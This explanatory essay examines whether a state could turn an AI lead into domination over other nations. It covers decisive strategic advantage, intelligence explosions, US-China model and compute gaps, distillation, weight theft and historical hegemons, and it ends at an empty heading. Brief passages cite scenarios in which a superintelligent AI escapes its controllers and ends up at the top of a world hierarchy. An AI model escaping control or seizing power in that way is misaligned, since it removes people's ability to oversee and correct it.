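# Whether a Single State or Project Could Use Superior AI to Dominate Other Nations

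## What it would mean for one state to dominate through AI

Governments are competing over artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. One question is whether a single government, or an AI project that it leads or joins, could turn a lead in the technology into lasting power over other states. Some writers think a lead of a few months could be enough to make that power permanent. Others expect AI to spread, as most technologies have, long before anyone could use it to dominate other states. The answer depends partly on forecasts about AI and partly on much older questions in international relations about what power consists of and when weaker states give way or resist.

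### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the standard at the level of the most competent humans. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. This is partly why people disagree about whether AGI already exists.

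Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI. This progress would continue until some shortage slowed it. The obvious candidate is a shortage of compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models.

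*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) defines a state's power as its relative capability to achieve what it wants in international affairs. Daniels and Chang doubt that anyone can measure it in general. Any reasonable index would have favored Britain in the American Revolutionary War, which Britain lost. Japan in 1938 had about half the population and a tenth of the national product of the United States, yet it built a navy that could challenge the American one. Inventions also change which resources give a state power. Railroads made steel more important, the internal combustion engine did the same for oil, and nuclear weapons for uranium. Daniels and Chang think compute could become another such resource.

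Political scientists distinguish between a state's resources and the influence it gets from them. Unipolarity, an international system with only one great power, is defined by resources. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) requires one state to be in a class by itself in population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and competent institutions. The United States easily met this standard in 2006, with over a quarter of world output and 46 percent of world military spending. A state has hegemony when it has enough influence to set the main terms of international politics and usually get its way against the others. A unipolar power may or may not be a hegemon, and Ikenberry and colleagues deliberately leave that open. Much depends on whether other states balance, by building up arms or forming alliances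 to offset the stronger state, or bandwagon, by siding with it.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the history of the idea

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an actor holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later work, such as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), still starts from that wording. An actor with this advantage could set up what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

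In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) explains how he reaches this conclusion. His argument depends on the gap in capability between the leading project and the next one. In past technological races, followers trailed by a few months to a few years. A lead of that length gives little advantage in capability while progress is slow. If capability doubles every two years, a project six months ahead is about 19 percent more capable than its follower. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. So a project that entered an intelligence explosion only slightly late might still be far inferior when the leader reached superintelligence.

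The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the same notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea of a start-up taking over the world, but a much weaker one for a large state. The United States already produces about a quarter of world output, so it would need only a threefold jump to match all other countries combined if their output stayed the same. Grace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because many different parties might control copies of it.

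Later definitions differ somewhat from Bostrom's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds permanence, requiring that the holder be able to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power indefinitely. The same paper calls it "not at all clear" that such an advantage will be possible. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal, for example, can devastate other nations without being able to govern them.

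In 2017, President Vladimir Putin said in a lesson that opened the Russian school year that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), the remark brought AI to the forefront of international politics. Some outlets reported it as a plan for Russian conquest. According to the fuller account in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017), Putin also called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share what it learned.

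Policy researchers were slower to take up the subject. At RAND, an American think tank with long ties to the military, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, described possible futures that differed in who controlled the technology, including a US government takeover and a surprise Chinese breakthrough. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, did the most to sharpen the argument. It argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, and he wrote for readers in government as much as in the industry. Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

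Think-tank work followed quickly. CNAS (2025) recommended ways to turn AI's "world-changing stakes" to America's advantage. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected papers that RAND had commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The contributors considered, among other things, whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. In June, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled the race as a game between the United States and China, much as an earlier generation had modeled nuclear strategy. By August, CNAS had turned from whether AGI would arrive to what either power could do with it, in a report that assumes AGI is imminent or already exists.

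### Three degrees of dominance

The word "dominance" covers at least three positions in this literature, and they differ enormously in what they would mean for everyone else.

The mildest form of dominance is leadership in AI. One state has the best models and the most compute, its companies sell to the world, and it has the most influence over standards. The AI company Anthropic described something like this in 2026, in a scenario where democracies set the rules and norms around AI. Other governments might resent such a leader, but they would keep their armies and still make most of their own decisions.

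Hegemony is a much greater degree of dominance, in which the leader can coerce most states on most matters. The nearest modern case is the United States after the Cold War. Monteiro writes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that the American fleet is larger than the other seventeen ocean-going navies combined, and that the United States can deny any other country access to space, airspace and the high seas. Yet he accepts that the other nuclear powers might avoid defeat in a defensive war against it, and he concludes that superior military power does not necessarily get states what they want.

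Complete domination, the position Bostrom defined, would let the leader disarm or govern every other state, including nuclear powers. No state has ever held this position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one form this could take, in which the leader makes its lead permanent by using threats or war to stop every other AI program in the world.

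Dominating other states is also different from using AI to seize power within one's own state. But a domestic takeover could contribute to international dominance. Forethought suggests that a small group that had staged a coup in the leading country might be more willing than an elected government to cut the rest of the world off from that country's technology.

Writers often present evidence for a lesser degree of dominance and then conclude a greater one. Putin's sentence moves directly from leading in AI to ruling the world. Aschenbrenner's chapter is the clearest example because he gives his evidence. He begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes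 this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years in AI could give a similar advantage. A few paragraphs later, he describes a larger advantage, enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can fire, and says that a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance".

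The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead can crush a conventional army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition drove it out of Kuwait without taking over its government. Monteiro cites the same war as a measure of American superiority, but his book goes on to argue that such superiority often achieves less than expected. Aschenbrenner does suggest ways to overcome a nuclear deterrent, including sensors that find submarines, swarms of tiny drones and mass-produced missile interceptors. These may or may not work, and they need a separate argument because the Gulf War didn't test them.

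A similar jump, from a claim about resources to a conclusion about influence, can happen in economics. Forethought asks whether one country could come to produce over 99 percent of world output, and treats this as a route to decisive strategic advantage without aggression. The inference is plausible, since an economy a hundred times the size of all others combined could presumably buy an overwhelming army. But Forethought openly sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force while the gap was opening, and the conclusion depends heavily on whether they would.

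Skeptics can make the opposite mistake. CNAS is right that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", but a determined government might still bring the conversion about, and even partial domination could do harm. A leader that could never disarm Russia might still dictate terms to many of the more than 180 states that have no nuclear weapons.

### The chain of steps

For one state to reach complete domination through AI, five things have to happen:

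1. A lead arises: one state or project gets clearly ahead.
2. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
3. The leader converts it into economic, military or infrastructural power.
4. That power moves other states to disarm, obey or give up competing.
5. Those states fail to stop the process before it is complete.

Amadori and colleagues find a shorter version of this argument among people who expect one state to dominate through AI, and call their view the dominance doctrine. It holds that automated AI research makes the lead insurmountable, the lead yields new weapons, and the weapons neutralize opponents. Dividing the argument into five steps makes it easier to see which steps critics dispute.

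Whether a state gains a lead depends on the current gap between the United States and China and on how fast AI progresses. Whether the lead lasts depends on technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others through trade, copying, publication or theft. The dominance doctrine holds that diffusion hardly matters, because any gap only widens once AI does the research. Theft is a problem for this view, since Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale on which only the top level withstands the best-resourced state operations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at level two or three and think no quick fix over a few months would bring them to level four or five.

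Turning superior AI into power over other states is a separate step. CNAS observes that AGI would add to a state's power only if it could carry out specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that factories could produce new weapons fast enough, given comparatively slow progress in robotics. If weapons come slowly, the leading state might still rely on economic growth or on a chokepoint, a link in a network or supply chain that one state controls and can close to others. An objection that rules out only one of these routes does not show that the others would fail.

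To dominate other nations, a state must then use its power to change what their governments do. Deterrence uses threats to stop a state from acting, while compellence uses threats to make it change what it is doing. Domination requires compellence on a very large scale, because rivals would have to give up programs and weapons they already have. Some of those rivals have a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack meant to destroy them. Rivals could also act before the leader makes demands, through balancing, sabotage, or preventive war, which is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises the possibility that a government might risk nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to its sovereignty.

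Complete domination requires every one of these steps, so failure at any of them prevents it. If each step had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, all of them would succeed about one time in three. Someone who expects an extreme intelligence explosion could reasonably argue that 80 percent is too low, because the explosion would widen the lead, speed up weapons development and give others less time to respond. Much of the disagreement about domination is disagreement about such an explosion. A leader that falls short of complete domination could still achieve a lesser degree of it, for example by coercing every country except its nuclear-armed rivals.

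This sequence assumes that the leader controls its own AI. Proponents of the dominance doctrine generally believe it would. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are far less sure. They list loss of control among the main hurdles for an American national project, along with keeping the lead and converting it into a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state with superintelligence might replace the anarchy of international politics with a hierarchy, and that the AI could end up at the top if it escaped control.

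## How large an AI lead could become and how long it could last

In late 2026 the best American AI models are several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and American companies own most of the world's compute. A lead of several months matters little if AI improves slowly, but it could matter a great deal if AI takes over the research that improves AI. Followers can close the gap by copying, downloading or stealing what the leader has.

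### The gap between American and Chinese models

Most published figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Using an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

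CAISI estimated both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. It rated the best American model, GPT-5.5, 460 points above DeepSeek V4, which means that GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, largely because DeepSeek had chosen different tests. On one set of contest mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

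The choice of test may also explain why some estimates are much smaller. Stanford's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), called the gap "effectively closed" that same spring, with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead. A lead of a few percent can represent many months of progress, particularly on tests where every good model scores close to perfect.

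In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which revived the argument over whether Chinese models had caught up with American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives much of its weight to short programming tasks and work by AI agents. On Epoch's broader index the gap was about five months. By late October a newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the leader, according to the Korean newspaper report *Chinese AI Hot on the Heels of the United States* (Park, 2026).

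All these figures are backward-looking. Lead time, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, is a forecast and can be longer. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview in April 2026. From the trend in Chinese models, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months later. The trends of the two fastest Chinese companies pointed to late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement.

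In cyberattack capability, Chinese developers took only five months to catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House select committee on China, describes an American developer's September finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. As recently as July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, never achieved the most serious kind of break-in in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20. The committee chairmen, who want tougher policy on Chinese models, concluded that a safe six-month margin "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. A follower can apparently catch up in a militarily useful skill well before it catches up overall.

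The gap could also grow again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying.

Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before its limited launch. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only in June. An outsider comparing public models in May would have missed more than two months of American progress. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they do less safety testing and so release them sooner.

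### Compute, talent and energy

The American lead in compute is much larger than the lead in models. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent. According to a newer Epoch AI estimate, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts chips by owner instead of location, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent. Because the newer estimate uses a different measure and leaves out some chips, the two figures don't show that China's share fell by two-thirds.

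Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Five percent of that is about 855,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million in 2025.

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best AI models with a twentieth of the world's compute. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports two explanations, which could both be true: federal agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models, and analysts also credit greater efficiency. But that share of compute would not be enough to run as many copies of the models as a rival with far more compute could, and in a contest between large AI workforces, the number of copies could matter as much as their quality.

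Talent is more evenly divided. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. The American lead therefore depends partly on people who could work elsewhere. American data centers use more energy than those of any other region, according to Stanford HAI, but China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If electricity became the main limit on AI, China's position would improve.

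No third country is close on all of these measures. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) estimates that European companies are six to 12 months behind the best models and finds that Europe hosts 5 percent of the world's AI compute. Kyle Chan told the House select committee in April 2026 that Beijing wants to spread AI through industry and public services and isn't aiming for AGI. If he is right, the United States could reach AGI first without much competition, although the Chinese government might change its mind if it saw this coming.

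### How a lead could widen

A leading company can widen its lead through ordinary business, because better models bring in revenue that pays for chips, which help to make still better models. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training, and the rest served customers. More compute also allows more experiments, which matter because researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it.

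An intelligence explosion would add a faster feedback loop. The number and speed of human researchers currently limit how fast AI improves. Once AI could do their work, a company could run a very large number of AI researchers on its own chips. Their discoveries would make AI software more efficient, so the same chips could run more or better AI researchers, who would make further discoveries. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months.

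Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and each doubling of the total research done brings *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last, and progress accelerates until it runs into some other limit. If *r* is one-half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing.

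This simple model leaves out experiments. A million AI researchers with no chips free to test their ideas might achieve little more than a thousand researchers would. A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the explosion everywhere, but it would hurt China more, because the five largest American owners of compute have more than ten times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

AI progress has already sped up once. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best scores on Epoch AI's index have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The speedup came from a new training method and doesn't show that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also warns that the speedup may be weaker on tasks whose results are hard to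 check.

### What a lag of six months amounts to

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and the best public models had reached 27 hours.

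If a follower is *L* months behind and the time horizon doubles every *D* months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. The table gives this ratio for several lags, at the current pace and at twice that pace.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 22 |
| 11 months | 8.3 | 69 |

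At the current pace, if the leader's AI can manage 27-hour tasks, a follower six months behind would manage tasks of about eight and a half hours. Grace described the same effect in her notes on Bostrom, where faster progress makes a lead of fixed length more valuable. The calculation assumes that the follower stays six months behind, which it might not. The pace could also change. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

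A tenfold advantage in task length would not necessarily make a country ten times as powerful. The measure covers mostly software work and requires models to succeed only half the time, which is far too unreliable for many military uses. It leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run, and whether it has the factories, energy and trained people to use them. Many valuable tasks are also short enough for both sides' models to complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes a related inference, that rising task lengths mean AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Even so, a large difference in task length could matter a great deal in AI research, where one side's models might run whole projects while the other's still needed supervision.

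### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a follower to catch up is to learn which approaches work, which saves it many failed experiments even when the leader keeps the details secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing the full method. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, according to the Stanford account.

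Open-weight models make catching up even easier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. By Epoch's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* found that open models took half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before.

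Openly published models limit the American lead over other countries. A government with no AI industry can download a model a few months behind the best, although it still needs the chips to run it. But this access depends on decisions by a few companies and governments. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights, countries without strong developers could fall much further behind.

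Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the House committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Nobody outside these companies knows how much these outputs helped. An analysis by scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would explain this, but so would training aimed at popular tests, or the fact that catching up is generally easier than leading.

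A leader could largely prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself. It would then lose the revenue from selling them, which pays for much of its compute. A government could replace that revenue with public money, so a state project might be able to afford secrecy more easily than a private company.

People also carry knowledge between companies and countries. The evidence is indirect, but knowledge is hard to contain when one country trains half of the field's top researchers and another employs many of the best.

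Stealing a model's weights would close the gap in model quality almost at once, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies could stop a well-resourced state from doing so. The thief would need the skill to run and improve the stolen model, but they note that AI may increasingly supply that skill. The thief would also still need chips. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, it would have an equally good model but could run far fewer copies of it.

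### Whether secrecy would become easier

Leaks have so far kept the American lead to months. People who expect a fast intelligence explosion argue that most leaks would stop mattering during one. Spies now recruit people, and employees who change jobs take what they know with them. But if AIs did all the research, very few humans would understand it, and a company might find it easier to stop its AIs from leaking than to silence thousands of employees. The leader's AIs could also defend its computers against a rival's weaker AIs.

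They also argue that research could move too fast for rivals to catch up by copying. If research ran 100 times faster than today and a rival still needed six months to obtain a new product, take it apart and copy it, the leader would meanwhile have made 50 years of progress at today's pace, and the copy would be obsolete.

The main reply is that AI would also speed up copying. A follower has more clues than the inventor had, so one with good AI of its own should be able to copy quickly. Spying and hacking may also account for only a small part of how technology spreads. Companies reveal a great deal by selling and demonstrating their products, and they would have strong reasons to keep selling abroad.

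Much of this disagreement depends on how good the follower's AI is. The argument about speed is convincing if only the leader has superintelligence and everyone else relies on human engineers, but probably not if the follower is a few months behind in an intelligence explosion of moderate speed. In a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion, a six-month lag might matter enormously. By one rough estimate, it would be like facing a rival with 1,000 times as many researchers, who think four times as fast and are much smarter.

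A leader that wanted to rely on secrecy would need to improve its security well before an intelligence explosion began. Until AI takes over the research, human employees still know the secrets, and security is still weak. A model stolen at that point could start a second intelligence explosion only weeks behind the first, though on fewer chips.

### If the explosion fizzles out

The intelligence explosion might also be small. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns to compute and data, where each improvement requires more of these resources than the last, so advancing the frontier becomes harder than catching up to it. Better algorithms might avoid this problem, since a more capable AI could find more efficient ways to train the next one. But algorithmic progress could also have diminishing returns, and philosophers and AI researchers still dispute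 whether it would.

An intelligence explosion that soon slowed down could still produce a very large gap for a while. Suppose the leader entered it six months before a follower, improved rapidly, and then reached a level beyond which progress was slow. A follower on the same path would reach that level about six months later, and the difference in AI quality would mostly disappear. A follower with fewer chips might take considerably longer, perhaps years, and would still have a smaller AI workforce when it got there. The leader's best chance to dominate would come before the follower caught up. It would have to use that time to gain an advantage the follower couldn't quickly match, such as factories, weapons or control of the chip supply, or to sabotage the follower's project.

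## How technological leaders became dominant powers, from the Dutch Republic to the United States

A state that led in AI would have to turn its lead into wealth, force and influence before its rivals caught up. The Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States each did something like this with the leading technologies of their time. The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, drew on this history in an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The Chinese site Huxiu carried it as *Former Google CEO Writes Jointly with Stanford Scholars* (2026). They argue that the United States and China are building a new kind of empire out of chips, models, energy and capital, and that the outcome may depend mainly on who can pay for the race. In the earlier cases, dominance took decades to build and owed much to major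 wars.

### The Dutch Republic

In the 1590s the Dutch, who were in revolt against Spain, found two ways to make shipping cheap. Their wind-powered sawmills cut timber far faster than men with handsaws. Their new cargo ship, the fluyt, had a large hold, and its simple rigging meant it needed a much smaller crew than competing ships. Cheap shipping won them most of the trade between the Baltic and western Europe. By about 1670 a country of some two million people owned roughly half of Europe's merchant tonnage.

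The Dutch were just as inventive in finance. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, sold shares to the public, and from 1609 the Bank of Amsterdam gave merchants a reliable way to make payments. By the 1650s the province of Holland could borrow at about 4 percent, which let a small country pay for large fleets and foreign soldiers. The Dutch company was also a military power. It could mint coins, raise armies, collect taxes and negotiate with kings as an equal.

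The Dutch Republic was powerful overseas but vulnerable at home. The Dutch East India Company took many of Portugal's trading posts in Asia, and in 1667 a Dutch fleet burned English warships at their moorings in the Medway. But the Dutch could never dictate to France, which had about ten times their population. In 1672 France and England attacked together, and the Dutch had to flood their own land to stop the French army. Four decades of expensive wars with France followed. By 1713 Britain, which had copied much of the Dutch system of public borrowing, was the stronger naval power. The Dutch had taken about 60 years to reach the height of their power and held it for about as long.

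### Britain

In 1769, James Watt patented a steam engine that burned much less coal, and Richard Arkwright patented a machine that spun cotton by water power. Henry Cort's process of 1784 let ironmakers refine iron with coal instead of scarce charcoal. The usual measure of what followed is the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimate of each country's share of world manufacturing. The table gives his percentages as they appear in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

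| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| France | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

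The early figures are rough because nobody counted the output of Chinese or Indian workshops in 1750. Estimates for those countries rely heavily on guesses about population and goods used per person. They also count cloth from village looms and steam-powered mills alike, so the large Chinese and Indian shares mostly reflect large populations. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints Bairoch's companion figures for output per person and calls them "far from perfect", though it accepts the basic trends. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) gives almost the same fall in India's share, from about 25 percent to 2 percent, but this may not be independent confirmation, since few such estimates exist.

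Britain gained much of its power before it took the lead in industry, a pattern that is clear even from rough figures. It won the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 with wooden sailing ships, when it produced only about 4 percent of the world's manufactured goods. It paid for its navy with taxes and borrowing. The British East India Company gained control of Bengal between 1757 and 1765, before Watt's and Arkwright's patents, when India's manufacturing output was about 13 times Britain's. The Mughal Empire was breaking up at the time, and the company could hire Indian soldiers and pay them from Indian taxes.

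Industry then made Britain much richer and extended its reach. By 1860, about 90 years after the patents, it did a fifth of the world's manufacturing. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt think territory mattered less to Britain's position than control of what the world economy depended on: coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and the London money market. But Britain still couldn't command the other great powers. It fought alongside France against Russia in the Crimean War, and it stood by while Prussia united Germany by force between 1864 and 1871.

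### The United States

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply most of the power in American factories until about 1920. To get the full benefit, owners had to redesign their buildings and rearrange the work. American manufacturers were also unusually good at using machine tools to make interchangeable parts, which led to Henry Ford's moving assembly line in 1913. The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing output between 1880 and 1900, and in output per person between 1900 and 1913.

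The United States did not turn much of this wealth into military force for another 40 years. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers. The government then turned American industry to war production. At the height of the war, Allied factories built more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as Axis factories, according to a CNAS article (2023). By 1945 the United States had the world's strongest economy, navy and air force, and the dollar was the basis of the new international monetary system.

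The United States also came closer than the Dutch or the British to governing other great powers. It ran the occupation of Japan and governed part of Germany for several years. But it could do so only because a coalition had defeated both countries in a total war, with the Soviet Union doing much of the fighting against Germany. Elsewhere, American influence depended partly on consent. The historian Geir Lundestad, whom Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt quote, called the American order an "empire by invitation" because many governments wanted American protection. The Soviet Union refused to join that order and took control of Eastern Europe while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs.

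### Rival explanations

One influential theory is that a state rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, known as leading sectors. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), George Modelski and William Thompson describe a cycle of roughly a century. A near-monopoly in new industries pays for a navy with global reach. A long war among the great powers follows, and the state that comes out ahead sets the rules afterward. Another burst of innovation keeps it ahead until its rivals catch up. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularized the theory of leading sectors, according to an IMF book review (2024).

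In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argues that a dominant state declines because it spends more and more on defending its position while its technology spreads to competitors that don't carry the same costs. Eventually it is too weak to uphold the arrangements it set up. Historically, the great powers have usually decided who will lead through what Gilpin calls a hegemonic war.

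A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, from *World Politics* (1958), attributes shifts in power between countries to industrialization within them. A large country that industrializes late will eventually pass a smaller one that did so early, and war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order has almost caught up. Germany's challenge to Britain fits this pattern well. The United States passed Britain without a war between them, which the theory explains by Americans' broad satisfaction with the British order. That may be true, but it is hard to tell how satisfied a state was without looking at whether it went to war.

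In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it through its whole economy fastest, whether or not it invented it. Such technologies, usually illustrated by steam power, electricity and computers, have so many uses that they change most of the economy. Ding thinks scholars of leading sectors have been studying the wrong thing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares the race to spread a technology to a marathon rather than the sprint most people had imagined.

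Ding argues that a technology spreads when a country trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it. A small elite of brilliant inventors is much less useful. During Britain's industrialization, mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for workers, and in the late twentieth century, American universities set up degrees in computer science. Decades can still pass between an invention and a noticeable rise in productivity.

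In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. Ding's advice to spread general-purpose technologies is of little use to a government that can't tell which new technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary in their patents. The objection is weaker for AI than for most inventions, because people already use AI in a very wide range of work. Drezner's other objection, that Ding leaves out politics, is harder to answer. A productive economy may explain why the United States could dominate in 1945, but not why it waited so long to arm.

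### Germany and Japan

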